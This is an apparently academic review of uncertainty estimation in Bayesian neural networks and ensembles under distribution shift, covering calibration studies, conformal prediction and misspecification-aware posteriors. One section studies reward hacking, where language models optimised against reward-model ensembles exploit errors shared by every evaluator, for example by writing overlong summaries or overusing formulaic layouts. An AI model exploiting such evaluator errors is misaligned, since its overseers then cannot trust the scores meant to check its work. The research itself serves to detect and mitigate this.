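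In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) compared five Bayesian scores for detecting unfamiliar images with four from ordinary networks, using at most 5,000 training images from MNIST or CIFAR-10. The Bayesian scores did better than the corresponding ordinary ones. So a Bayesian network can be the better detector when training data are scarce, even though networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) classified images less accurately than conventionally trained ones on the smallest MNIST datasets.

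Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make the more basic objection that uncertainty about an image's class is different from unfamiliarity of the image. Every network may confidently classify a photograph of an unknown animal as a cat, while all of them may give uncertain predictions for a familiar cat in poor light. They argue that larger models, more data and better estimates of the spread do not remove this mismatch. They criticise feature-based methods on similar grounds, because an image with unusual features may still come from the same source as the training data. A user who needs to know whether an input is unfamiliar should test for that separately rather than infer it from the width of the interval.

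### When the relation changes but the inputs do not

The failures described so far involve covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation of outcome to input stays the same. In concept shift the relation itself changes, and a Bayesian interval cannot reflect the change. The posterior predictive distribution depends only on the new input, the training data, the likelihood and the prior. If these stay the same, so does the interval, even if the relation has reversed.

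For example, suppose the five networks from the first worked example predict a building's electricity use and give an interval of 8.98 to 11.02 for a new observation. If the true average is 10 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the interval contains about 96% of outcomes. The owner then installs equipment that adds 1 unit of demand at every temperature. The interval stays the same but now contains about 52% of outcomes.

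The change would show up quickly in new outcomes. The average error over four of them would be about 1, with a standard error of 0.25 from the noise. Monitoring the inputs would not help, because the weather has not changed. Neither would sampling the posterior more accurately or adding more data from before the installation.

A modeller who expects change can allow for it, for example by letting the relation in the model drift over time. The interval then widens as the training data get older. But the rate of widening depends on the assumed drift and on past changes, so the interval on the day after the installation would be the same as it would have been without the installation.

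### Inputs chosen by optimisation

Sometimes the unusual inputs come from using the model to make choices, as when a chemist makes the molecule with the highest predicted strength or a robot takes the action with the best predicted result. A search for high predictions also finds inputs for which the model overestimates the result, so a small error can become a dangerous one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this problem in programs that plan with a learned model.

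If the prior and likelihood were correct and the posterior exact, this search would not make the intervals less reliable, because the spread would still match the expected squared error at whichever input the search picked. The intervals become unreliable when the sampled networks share an error that the posterior does not account for.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out the mathematics for groups of models that score the answers of a language model. In the simplest case, the error of model $j$ is $c+u_j$, where $c$ is common to all $J$ models and the $u_j$ are independent, with equal variances. Then

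$$\text{variance of the average's error}=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$$

$$\text{expected spread}=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

The common error is missing from the second line because it shifts every model's score by the same amount. No other statistic computed from the scores can recover it either. If we add some amount to an answer's true quality and subtract it from every model's error, all the scores stay the same. We therefore cannot use the scores alone to tell a good answer from one that every model overrates.

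Suppose there are four models, where $c$ has variance 0.56 and each $u_j$ has variance 0.44. The error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.82, while the spread is 0.57. Now suppose a program generates many equally good candidates and picks the one with the highest average score. The next table assumes that errors are Gaussian and independent between candidates.

| Number of candidates | Average error of the one picked | Spread |
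|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 2.05 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 2.65 | 0.57 |

Searching more candidates increases the error in the chosen candidate's score without widening the spread between the models' predictions, because under these assumptions the models' disagreement is independent of their average error. With 100 candidates, the score is too high by about three and a half times the spread. If the candidates differed in real quality, the search would partly select for that, and the error would be smaller. The assumed correlation is realistic because in Afrin and Shihab's tests, a panel of four models was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to the variances used here.

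### What ensembles of reward models have shown

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in reward models, which predict how highly people would rate a language model's answer. Developers train the language model to get high predicted ratings, or generate many answers and keep the one that scores best. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), ensembles are the main way to measure a reward model's uncertainty, and a Laplace approximation over some of the weights is a Bayesian alternative. Few of these systems sample from a full posterior, but they also use disagreement between predictions to measure uncertainty.

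In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models with different random seeds and rated each answer by either the lowest of the five scores or their mean minus a multiple of their variance. A larger reward model supplied the training labels, and its scores were treated as the true scores. When they used either method to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers, the true score of the chosen answer never started to fall as the number of answers grew, even with a quarter of the training labels reversed. With those noisy labels, picking by the mean alone eventually led to worse answers.

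When Coste and colleagues trained the language model against the ensemble, the cautious scores reduced the damage but did not prevent it until they added a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, preventing the damage took a penalty twenty times larger, which noticeably lowered performance.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human ratings and reached a more cautious conclusion. For each task and model size, they fine-tuned five separately pretrained networks five times each, producing 25 reward models with almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when they used one reward model to select the best of several answers, reward models built from other pretrained networks scored that answer much lower, while those built from the same network also tended to overrate it. Training a language model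 against one reward model made the scores from all 25 spread further apart, so the spread did give some warning.

Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both worked better than single models. Neither kind of ensemble removed the errors that every member gave high scores to. Language models trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic layouts.

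The two studies differ partly because they used different standards of truth. Coste and colleagues treated the model that supplied the labels as correct by definition, so their experiments could not include errors from people's own ratings. Eisenstein and colleagues' results are therefore the better guide to practice, although they also relied on larger models to judge most of the answers.

Newer systems often share even more between members, because separate networks take a lot of compute. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that share one frozen language model and differ only in their final layer. The ten final layers have 20,480 trainable weights in total, compared with about two billion weights in the shared network. A Laplace approximation over the last layer has the same limitation, since every sampled network uses the same internal features.

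*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) studied a model that predicts a robot's movements with five small output layers on top of one shared network. Each member of this ensemble had 89% of its weights in common with the others. The paper points out that disagreement among the members cannot reflect uncertainty that is missing from the shared network. Separate networks did better, but they had 3.5 times as many weights, and at equal size their remaining advantage was too small for the experiment to confirm.

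Afrin and Shihab tested whether penalising disagreement still helps. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school-level mathematics problems, and five reward models chose among them. The plain average picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems and the penalised score for 10.8%, a difference of one problem. Perfect selection would have picked a correct answer for about 37%. Using all five reward models was better than using one by about 3 percentage points. The language model rarely answered correctly, so the test could have missed a modest benefit from the penalty, but the results don't support the idea that disagreement exposes the worst errors.

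Only information from outside the ensemble can reveal a shared error. A user who selects inputs by optimisation should measure the real outcome for some of them, because ordinary held-out data contain few similar inputs. These checks are noisy too, and Afrin and Shihab show that noise in a single check cannot be distinguished from an error shared by every model. If the shared error has a variance of 0.56 and the check has a noise variance of 0.5, the estimated variance of the shared error is 1.06. Two checks with independent noise solve this, because the covariance between the errors measured against the first check and those measured against the second excludes the noise.

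## What comparisons under distribution shift have found

When test data differ from the training data, the average of several networks is usually more accurate and less overconfident than a single network, but it can still be far too confident. This finding comes from studies that train many methods on the same data and compare them on such test data. Any such difference is called distribution shift, a term that includes both covariate shift and concept shift.

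The comparisons address three questions:

- Does accuracy hold up?
- Does stated confidence, the probability a classifier gives to its chosen class, still match the share of correct answers?
- Are the most uncertain predictions still the likeliest to be wrong?

A classifier's confidence can be too high on new data and still help identify its errors. Suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 75% while average confidence stays at 95%. The classifier is now badly overconfident, but if its errors are still among its least confident predictions, a reviewer can find most of them by checking those first. Nearly all the comparisons test classifiers, where high confidence corresponds to a narrow interval.

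### Artificially corrupted data

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained classifiers on images, text and advertising data. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each.

One of their measures was the expected calibration error, which is computed by grouping predictions by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps weighted by group size. The next table gives the median and upper quartile of this error across the corrupted test sets, in percentage points.

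| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 13.5 | 27.5 | 10.6 | 14.8 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

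Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the corruption increased. Deep ensembles were the most accurate on corrupted images and the best calibrated under strong corruption. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network gave no benefit under medium or strong corruption, so the ensemble's advantage did not come simply from having more weights.

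Temperature scaling divides a network's outputs by one number, chosen on held-out data, before turning them into probabilities. It worked well on ordinary and slightly corrupted test images, but much less well on strongly corrupted ones. On the advertising data, where Ovadia and colleagues replaced some categories at random, it raised the median calibration error from 9.7 to 11.3 points. Good calibration on ordinary held-out data is therefore weak evidence of good calibration after a shift.

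They also checked the most confident predictions in a test with DNA sequences. The classifiers had learned to recognise ten classes of bacteria, and the test mixed sequences from those classes with sequences from 60 others. Even for the best method, the deep ensemble, fewer than 65% of the predictions with at least 90% confidence were correct. Any prediction for an unknown class is wrong, so this percentage would be higher if the mixture contained fewer unknown bacteria.

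### Real-world shifts and the direction of the error

Blurred photographs may not represent the changes that users meet in practice, so *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) used six datasets from WILDS, a collection in which the shifts come from real applications. The tasks include recognising animals in photographs from new camera locations, classifying land use in satellite images from different years, and identifying toxic online comments. For five of the six datasets, training started from a network already trained on other data.

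The ordinary calibration error does not show whether a classifier is too confident or not confident enough. Seligmann and colleagues removed the absolute value to get a signed version:

$$\mathrm{sECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\big(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big)$$

Here $B_m$ is a group of predictions with similar confidence, $N$ is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the group's accuracy and average confidence. The sum equals overall accuracy minus overall average confidence, however the predictions are grouped, so a negative value means overconfidence.

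That makes the number easy to interpret, but overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out. Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 99% on half the cases and 81% on the other half, and is right 90% of the time on each half. Its signed error is zero, yet 10% of its most confident predictions are wrong, when a confidence of 99% implies 1%. Seligmann and colleagues therefore report the unsigned error as well.

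The next table compares single networks with deep ensembles on shifted data. The last column is the signed calibration error in percentage points.

| Task | Method | Accuracy | Average confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Single network | 70.8% | 84.8% | −14.0 |
| Animals | Deep ensemble | 75.2% | 76.7% | −1.5 |
| Land use, all regions | Single network | 51.8% | 87.1% | −35.3 |
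| Land use, all regions | Deep ensemble | 56.9% | 69.7% | −12.8 |
| Land use, worst region | Single network | 31.0% | 83.6% | −52.6 |
| Land use, worst region | Deep ensemble | 34.2% | 61.3% | −27.1 |
| Comments, worst group | Single network | 42.0% | 77.3% | −35.3 |
| Comments, worst group | Deep ensemble | 41.9% | 76.8% | −34.9 |

The ensemble almost eliminated overconfidence on the animal photographs. In the worst region for land use, it halved the gap between confidence and accuracy but was still right only a third of the time, with an average confidence of 61%.

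The ensemble made almost no difference on the comments. Seligmann and colleagues suspect this is because its members all started from the same pretrained language model and ended near the same peak of the posterior. This can't be the whole explanation, because their image ensembles also started from a shared pretrained model, and those ensembles did help.

Another method, SWAG, fits a Gaussian to the weights that a network passes through late in training. It reduced overconfidence to 18 points in the worst group of comments. But across all comments it was underconfident by 15 points, so at least part of the improvement came from lower confidence everywhere.

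The direction of the error can also change as the shift grows. Seligmann and colleagues included the HMC networks of Izmailov and colleagues in a comparison on CIFAR-10, with these results:

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Signed error, ordinary images | Accuracy, strongest corruption | Signed error, strongest corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 92.5% | −4.5 | 68.9% | −21.7 |
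| Deep ensemble | 94.4% | +0.3 | 73.3% | −7.5 |
| Ensemble of SWAG fits | 94.0% | +9.9 | 72.8% | +8.2 |
| HMC | 90.3% | +6.8 | 59.2% | −5.4 |

HMC was underconfident on ordinary images and overconfident on badly corrupted ones. A method that is underconfident on ordinary test data may therefore not be underconfident on other data.

One of the six tasks, predicting the wealth of areas in Africa from satellite images, tested intervals rather than class probabilities. Seligmann and colleagues compared the intervals' actual coverage with their stated coverage at several levels and averaged the differences. After the shift, coverage was on average 28 percentage points too low for the deep ensemble and 38 points too low for a single network.

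Most of that shortfall existed before the shift, since the ensemble's coverage was already 23 points too low on familiar data. The noise setting probably explains much of it. Seligmann and colleagues fixed the noise standard deviation at 0.1, the value a single network had reached in training, but the ensemble's typical error was 0.39 on familiar data and 0.50 on shifted data. To make up the difference on familiar data, the ensemble members' predictions would have needed a standard deviation of about 0.38, almost four times the noise.

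### Sleep scoring in mice and rats

A more recent comparison, *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026), uses a task from drug research laboratories. The networks label every four seconds of electrical recordings from a rodent's brain and muscles as wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep.

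Sørensen and colleagues trained on 169 day-long recordings of ordinary mice and kept 36 recordings from other mice of the same kind as a familiar test set. They then tested the networks on five other cohorts:

- 28 recordings of mice with a form of narcolepsy
- 4 and 6 recordings of ordinary mice from two other laboratories
- 4 recordings of mutant mice from another laboratory
- 8 recordings of rats from another laboratory

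In these cohorts, the outside laboratories used a different type of signal in one of the three channels, and their own scorers labelled the recordings. If those scorers followed different conventions, the same signal could have a different label, which would be concept shift. Because these changes occurred together, the study cannot separate their effects.

The nine methods were a last-layer Laplace approximation, two forms of variational inference, Langevin dynamics, SWAG, SWA (a simpler version of SWAG that only averages the weights), and ensembles of ordinary, SWA and SWAG networks. Sørensen and colleagues applied all nine to two architectures, U-Sleep and CNN-GRU. U-Sleep is fully convolutional, while CNN-GRU combines convolutional layers with a recurrent layer that carries information along the sequence.

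The next table compares single networks with deep ensembles of ten networks. The typical probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a method assigned to the human scorer's label. The last row shows the average height of the risk–coverage curve over all shares of predictions that a user might keep.

| | U-Sleep, single | U-Sleep, ensemble | CNN-GRU, single | CNN-GRU, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
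| Accuracy, familiar data | 93.8% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| Accuracy, shifted data | 84.6% | 89.0% | 86.4% | 88.0% |
| Typical probability, familiar data | 83% | 87% | 85% | 87% |
| Typical probability, shifted data | 62% | 74% | 66% | 71% |
| Calibration error, familiar data | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Calibration error, shifted data | 7.7 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Average error rate of kept predictions, shifted data | 5.4% | 2.7% | 5.5% | 3.6% |

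Accuracy fell on the shifted cohorts for every method, but it fell less for ensembles. The main accuracy measure was the F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, averaged so that each sleep stage counts equally. On familiar data, the best method improved this score by 2.2 points for U-Sleep and 1.4 for CNN-GRU. On shifted data, the best gains were 6.5 points for U-Sleep and 2.6 for CNN-GRU.

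The gain for CNN-GRU is uncertain. The single network's score had a 95% interval of ±3.2 points, based on five training runs. Sørensen and colleagues also drew all their ensembles from one pool of 20 networks, so the ensembles overlapped and the study probably understates how much ensemble results vary.

The ensemble's effect on calibration depended on the architecture. On shifted data, it reduced the calibration error from 7.7 to 4.7 points for U-Sleep but hardly changed it for CNN-GRU. The typical probability rose for both because it also increases with accuracy.

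Not every method helped. The last-layer Laplace approximation gave the same results as the single network to the reported precision. For CNN-GRU, the ensemble of SWA networks was among the most accurate methods on familiar data, at 95.5%, but its accuracy on shifted data was 85.8%, slightly below that of a single ordinary network.

Spindle, an older sleep-scoring program, was accurate but poorly calibrated. After Sørensen and colleagues retrained it on the same data, it was right 88.6% of the time on the shifted cohorts, about as often as the deep ensembles. But its typical probability was only 51% and its calibration error was 8.9 points, because it assigned probabilities near 100% to most of its answers, including many wrong ones.

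### Ranking errors, and disagreement between human scorers

Even a single network's uncertainty was still useful for ranking errors after the shift. Keeping U-Sleep's predictions in random order would give an average error rate of about 15%. Keeping the least uncertain first lowered it to 5.4% with the single network and 2.7% with the deep ensemble.

The ensemble did better partly because it made fewer errors overall. Dividing each average by the method's overall error rate adjusts for this and gives 35% for the single U-Sleep network and 25% for the ensemble, so the ensemble also ranked its errors better. For CNN-GRU, the figures are 40% and 30%.

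These rankings used the total uncertainty of each prediction. Ranking by the spread alone was slightly worse for deciding which predictions to check, with an average error rate of 3.1% for the U-Sleep ensemble and 4.1% for the CNN-GRU ensemble.

Two people had independently scored the recordings from the outside laboratories, so Sørensen and colleagues could test whether uncertainty was higher where the scorers disagreed. It was, but averaging networks did not improve detection of the disputed four-second windows. A single U-Sleep network detected them with an AUC of 0.76 and a single CNN-GRU network with an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The nine methods scored between 0.71 and 0.77.

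This is less surprising if the scorers disagree because the signal is ambiguous. Every network can learn to predict this kind of noise, and training more networks does not reduce it. In the U-Sleep ensemble, the noise part of the uncertainty had an AUC of 0.80 and the spread between networks only 0.69, which fits this explanation. But the difference was smaller or absent for some other methods, and Sørensen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from using the noise part alone. The training labels also came from a single scorer, so the networks never saw two people label the same window differently.

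A method can be better at detecting unfamiliar recordings without being better at ranking errors. For CNN-GRU, the ensemble of SWA networks was the best of the nine methods at distinguishing shifted recordings from familiar ones, with an AUC of 0.85 compared with 0.75 for a single network. Yet its average error rate for kept predictions was 5.5%, the same as the single network's.

### Whether disagreement predicts a robot's failures

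In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) separately trained two networks to control a robot and measured how much the networks disagreed at the start of ten simulated household tasks. Such a network, called a policy, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

Disagreement identified the harder tasks well. Its rank correlation with failure was 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match, but counting the training demonstrations for each task gave 0.82. Both figures are averages over two stages. At the first stage, the policies had seen demonstrations of only three of the ten tasks. They succeeded in 70–88% of attempts at those three and almost always failed at the other seven, so a score could do well just by separating the two groups.

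By the second stage, the policies had seen some demonstrations of every task. Within a task, disagreement then hardly predicted which starting situations would lead to failure, with an AUC of 0.55. Chance was part of the reason, since 44% of the variance in outcomes came from differences between repeated attempts from the same starting situation, which no score calculated beforehand can predict.

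Keller and colleagues then trained new policies on all ten tasks and changed their inputs, for example by blacking out the camera on the robot's wrist or rewording the instruction. Disagreement now predicted failure within a task much better, with an AUC of 0.75. A score that takes less compute, which measures how far an input lies from the training inputs in a single policy's internal features, reached 0.79.

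Handing over control is not always worthwhile, even when the warning is accurate. When the wrist camera was blacked out, the first policy never succeeded, while a backup policy trained with such changes succeeded half the time. When the other camera had moved, both policies did about equally badly, so switching gave no benefit.

### Why the rankings differ

Ensembles have done best most consistently, but no method has come first in every test. Ovadia and colleagues found that variational inference was the most robust method on shifted MNIST digits, but that it did badly on the advertising data and was hard to get working on ImageNet. They concluded that the ranking of methods on MNIST did not reflect the ranking on other datasets.

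Whether a Bayesian method improves accuracy can depend on the architecture, even when the data are the same. In the sleep study, one form of variational inference raised accuracy on the shifted cohorts from 86.4% to 87.9% with CNN-GRU but lowered it from 84.6% to 82.1% with U-Sleep.

Results also depend on settings that look minor, such as the number of networks sampled. Seligmann and colleagues tested a last-layer Laplace approximation on microscope images of cells, with 1,139 possible classes. On shifted images, its accuracy was 1.0% with ten sampled networks and 6.1% with a hundred, compared with 8.3% for a single ordinary network. A comparison that used only ten samples would greatly understate the method's accuracy.

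Different summaries of the same results can also favour different methods. On the shifted sleep recordings, the deep ensemble had the highest typical probability for both architectures, but the ensemble of SWAG networks had the better average rank across the cohorts. One cohort with large differences can heavily affect an average, while ranks ignore the size of the differences. Two of the five cohorts had only four recordings each, so a few unusual animals could affect either summary.

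### Why beating a single network is not enough

A method can improve every average reported in these studies without making its most confident predictions any more reliable. In the sleep study, the deep ensemble reduced U-Sleep's errors on shifted data from 154 to 110 per thousand predictions. It could have done this by correcting only predictions that the single network was already unsure about, leaving every confident error in place.

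The lower average error rate among kept predictions is some evidence against this, because the average gives the most weight to errors in the most confident predictions. But the average, like the risk–coverage curve it comes from, depends only on how the predictions rank by confidence, not on the confidence values themselves.

To rely on a narrow interval or a confident prediction, a user needs to know how often such predictions are wrong in the new setting. In the DNA test, the best method's confident predictions were wrong more than a third of the time. A laboratory that wants to use a sleep-scoring network on a new strain of mice could have a person label some of the windows where the network is most confident. If the network made no errors on 300 independent windows, its true error rate on such windows would probably be below 1%. Windows from the same animal are not independent, though,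 so the laboratory would need to take them from many animals.

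## Correcting the intervals, and what each correction guarantees

Each correction repairs one fault and assumes that the others are absent. Rescaling corrects the overall width of intervals on familiar data, but it cannot repair a model of the wrong shape. No adjustment based only on old data can account for a later change in how the outcome depends on the input. Users therefore need to know which fault their intervals have before choosing a correction.

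### Recalibration on familiar data

If held-out data show that the intervals are too narrow, the user can widen them. The simplest recalibration multiplies every stated standard deviation by the same number, chosen to match the size of the observed errors. This corrects the intervals at every coverage level only if the errors have the assumed shape. In the earlier example of Gaussian predictions with heavy-tailed errors, the 90% intervals were already right, but the 50% intervals needed to be 21% narrower and the 99% intervals 59% wider. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) warns that a single measure of uncertainty, such as a standard deviation, may not scale correctly from one coverage level to another.

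A recalibration curve corrects each probability level separately. For every held-out case, the user calculates the probability the network gave to outcomes at or below the one that occurred. If the network's predictions were calibrated, these probabilities would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If 4% of them are below 0.01, the network's 1% limit is really a 4% limit, and the user relabels it. With few held-out cases, the curve is rough, especially at the extremes.

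Split conformal prediction is a form of rescaling with an exact guarantee. It needs a calibration set of held-out cases. For a target of 90%, the steps are:

1. For each of the $n$ calibration cases, divide the size of the error by the stated total standard deviation.
2. Sort the ratios and take the $k$th smallest, where $k$ is $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up.
3. For a new case, multiply the stated standard deviation by that ratio and extend the interval that far on either side of the prediction.

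With 199 calibration cases, $k$ is 180. Suppose the 180th smallest ratio is 2.4. Replacing the Gaussian multiplier of 1.645 with 2.4 makes every 90% interval 46% wider. For the five networks in the first worked example, whose total standard deviation was 0.52, the interval grows from 10.0 ± 0.85 to 10.0 ± 1.25.

The new case also has a ratio, which is still unknown. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its ratio is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200 among all the ratios. The interval contains the outcome whenever that rank is 180 or lower, so the probability is 180/200, or 90%. The Bayesian proof used a similar argument about ranks, but it relied on the true value being a draw from the posterior, whereas this argument holds even if the network, prior and noise model are all wrong.

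The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be interchangeable. If the calibration readings come from ten buildings and the next reading comes from an eleventh, the guarantee no longer applies. The 90% coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 199 calibration cases, the true coverage varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points.

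The guarantee holds for any positive number the user divides the errors by, so the choice affects only the interval widths. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Image Regression Models* (2026) explains that plain conformal prediction uses the errors without dividing them and gives every case an interval of the same width. Scaled versions divide each error by an estimate of the uncertainty at that input, and the paper describes an estimate based on how much the outcomes vary among the nearest training examples. A Bayesian network's total standard deviation is also a natural choice, provided it is larger where the errors are larger.

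All these methods compare predictions with observed outcomes, so they correct the interval for a new observation but not the interval for the underlying function. They also do not show whether the spread is right.

### Why overall coverage is not coverage at each input

In the earlier example of 1,000 held-out cases, overall coverage was already 90%, so conformal prediction would leave the intervals almost unchanged. The correction wouldn't help a user who relies only on narrow intervals, because the narrowest fifth would still contain only 78% of their outcomes.

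No method can guarantee 90% coverage at every input without assumptions about how outcomes depend on inputs. Suppose one input in 10,000 is of a rare kind whose outcomes follow a different pattern. A calibration set of 199 cases has a 98% chance of containing none of them. To be sure of covering such outcomes whatever they are, an interval would have to include every possible value. If the user can't tell which inputs are of the rare kind, every interval would have to be that wide.

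The user can achieve the target coverage within each of a few large groups by dividing the cases, for example by interval width, and repeating the three steps in each group. In the 1,000-case example, if errors are Gaussian within each fifth, the narrowest fifth of intervals would become 34% wider and the widest fifth 16% narrower. Each group's correction then depends on fewer calibration cases, so its true coverage varies more. With 40 calibration cases in a group, the standard deviation of the true coverage is almost 5 percentage points, and with fewer than nine, no finite interval meets a 90% target.

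In the doctoral thesis *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, Huang (2026) says that Bayesian learning offers "empirical reliability" and conformal prediction offers "certified reliability". Huang adds that conformal prediction tends to give uninformative answers when the underlying model is poor. A bad model can meet a coverage target only with very wide intervals, so the coverage guarantee does not show that the predictions are useful.

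### Posteriors that score the pooled prediction

Rescaling can reduce a misspecified model's coverage where it is already lowest. For the straight-line model with learned noise, coverage was slightly too high overall but far too low at the ends of the range. Conformal prediction would therefore narrow the intervals slightly, and coverage at the ends would fall further.

Other corrections change the posterior itself, so that it stays wide when no single setting of the weights can explain the data. The ordinary posterior is the distribution $q$ that minimises

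$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w)\big]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}{n}$$

where $p$ in the last term is the prior. The first term scores each setting of the weights separately and then averages the scores, which is why $q$ narrows around the single best setting as the data accumulate.

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, average the predictions first and then score the result. With the logarithmic score, that means minimising

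$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[p(y_i\mid x_i,w)\big]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}{n}$$

A model with one unknown shows the difference. Suppose it assumes that outcomes are Gaussian with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1. In reality, half the outcomes come from a Gaussian centred on −2 and half from one centred on 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. With enough data, the ordinary posterior settles on a mean of 0, and its 90% interval of ±1.645 contains only 36% of outcomes. The predictively oriented posterior puts half its probability close to −2 and half close to 2. Its pooled prediction matches the real distribution, so its 90% interval of ±3.28 contains 90% of outcomes.

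In a wide posterior of this kind, the probability near −2 is the share of the data that this value describes best, not the chance that −2 is the true mean, as it would be in an ordinary posterior. If the model is right, one value describes all the data, and the posterior narrows around it as usual.

Several older generalised posteriors lack this property. They replace the likelihood with another score or give the data less weight, but they still score each setting separately. *Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering* (2026) points out that such posteriors also narrow around a single setting, whether or not the model is right. For example, counting each observation as 0.4 of an observation, roughly as Grünwald and van Ommen's method did in the coin-toss experiment, makes a Gaussian posterior 1.6 times as wide at any sample size, but its width still shrinks towards zero as the data grow.

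McLatchie and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their method's predictions approach the best that any average over the model's settings can achieve. The guarantee applies to the overall score, not to coverage at each input, and the best average may still be poor. Any average of straight lines is a straight line, so for the curve the method would widen the interval but the prediction would stay straight.

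Computation has been the main obstacle, because this posterior has no formula that a standard sampler can use. In *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors*, McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026) instead sample $m$ settings together and score their pooled prediction, which gives a joint distribution that does have a usable formula. They prove that this approximation adds an error of order $1/m$ to the predictive score, and they demonstrate the method on problems from epidemiology, spatial statistics and nuclear physics. For a network with a million weights, each draw with $m=20$ would contain 20 million weights, which is a serious computational burden.

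### Misspecification-aware regression for data with almost no noise

For models that imitate slow computer simulations, Swinburne and Perez (2024), in *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime*, developed a much faster way to get a posterior that stays wide. The method requires that the data contain almost no noise, meaning that the simulation gives practically the same answer every time. It also requires that no single setting of the model reproduces all the answers and that there are many more data points than parameters.

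They start from the same pooled score. When the noise is close to zero, even one training point that no sampled model reproduces makes this score extremely bad. A good posterior must therefore include, for every training point, some settings that fit it exactly. No setting fits all the points, so the posterior cannot shrink to a single setting, however much data there is.

For a model that is linear in its parameters, the algorithm is short:

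1. Fit the model to all the data by least squares, which gives parameters $w^*$.
2. For each training point $i$, find the parameters that fit this point exactly and raise the total squared error as little as possible.
3. Find the smallest box in parameter space that contains all these solutions.
4. Draw models at random from the box, and use the range or standard deviation of their predictions as the error bar.

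The second step has an exact formula,

$$w_i=w^*+\frac{y_i-f(x_i,w^*)}{h_i}\,A\,\phi(x_i)$$

where $\phi(x_i)$ lists the features of point $i$, $A$ is the inverse of the average of $\phi\phi^{\top}$ over the data, and $h_i=\phi(x_i)^{\top}A\,\phi(x_i)$. Fitting takes about twice as long as ordinary Bayesian linear regression.

The straight line fitted to $y=x^2$ without noise shows the effect. The least-squares line is flat at 0.333. The line that fits the point at $x=0$ exactly is flat at 0, and the one that fits the point at $x=1$ is $0.5+0.5x$. Over all points, the lines' heights at $x=0$ run from 0 to 0.5 and their slopes from −0.5 to 0.5, and these ranges define the box. The predictions then range from 0 to 0.5 at $x=0$ and from −0.5 to 1 at $x=1$. This range contains the whole curve and touches it at those two inputs.

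The box is constructed to cover every training point. Whether it covers new points depends on how closely they resemble the training points, and Swinburne and Perez recommend a separate check for inputs far from the data. Noisy data would also be a problem, because the method would treat each random error as something to reproduce exactly.

### Results for models of atomic energies

The method's main application is interatomic potentials, which predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on them. Their training data come from quantum-mechanical calculations, which are almost free of noise. Swinburne and Perez first tested the method on tungsten with a 1,596-parameter potential. As the number of training points per parameter rose from 0.06 to 33, the share of test values outside the range of predictions fell from 2% to 0.2%. The predicted average error was 23% above the actual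 one, so the range was not excessively wide.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials*, Perez, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 500 sampled models. The reference value lay outside the models' range for 2.1% of 3,000 test energies and 3.3% of 53,493 force components. By the earlier argument about ranks, the range of 500 exact posterior samples from a correct model would miss only 0.4% of reference values, so even these wide ranges were somewhat too narrow. The rates are higher than in the first test, possibly because the training gave more weight to low-energy arrangements.

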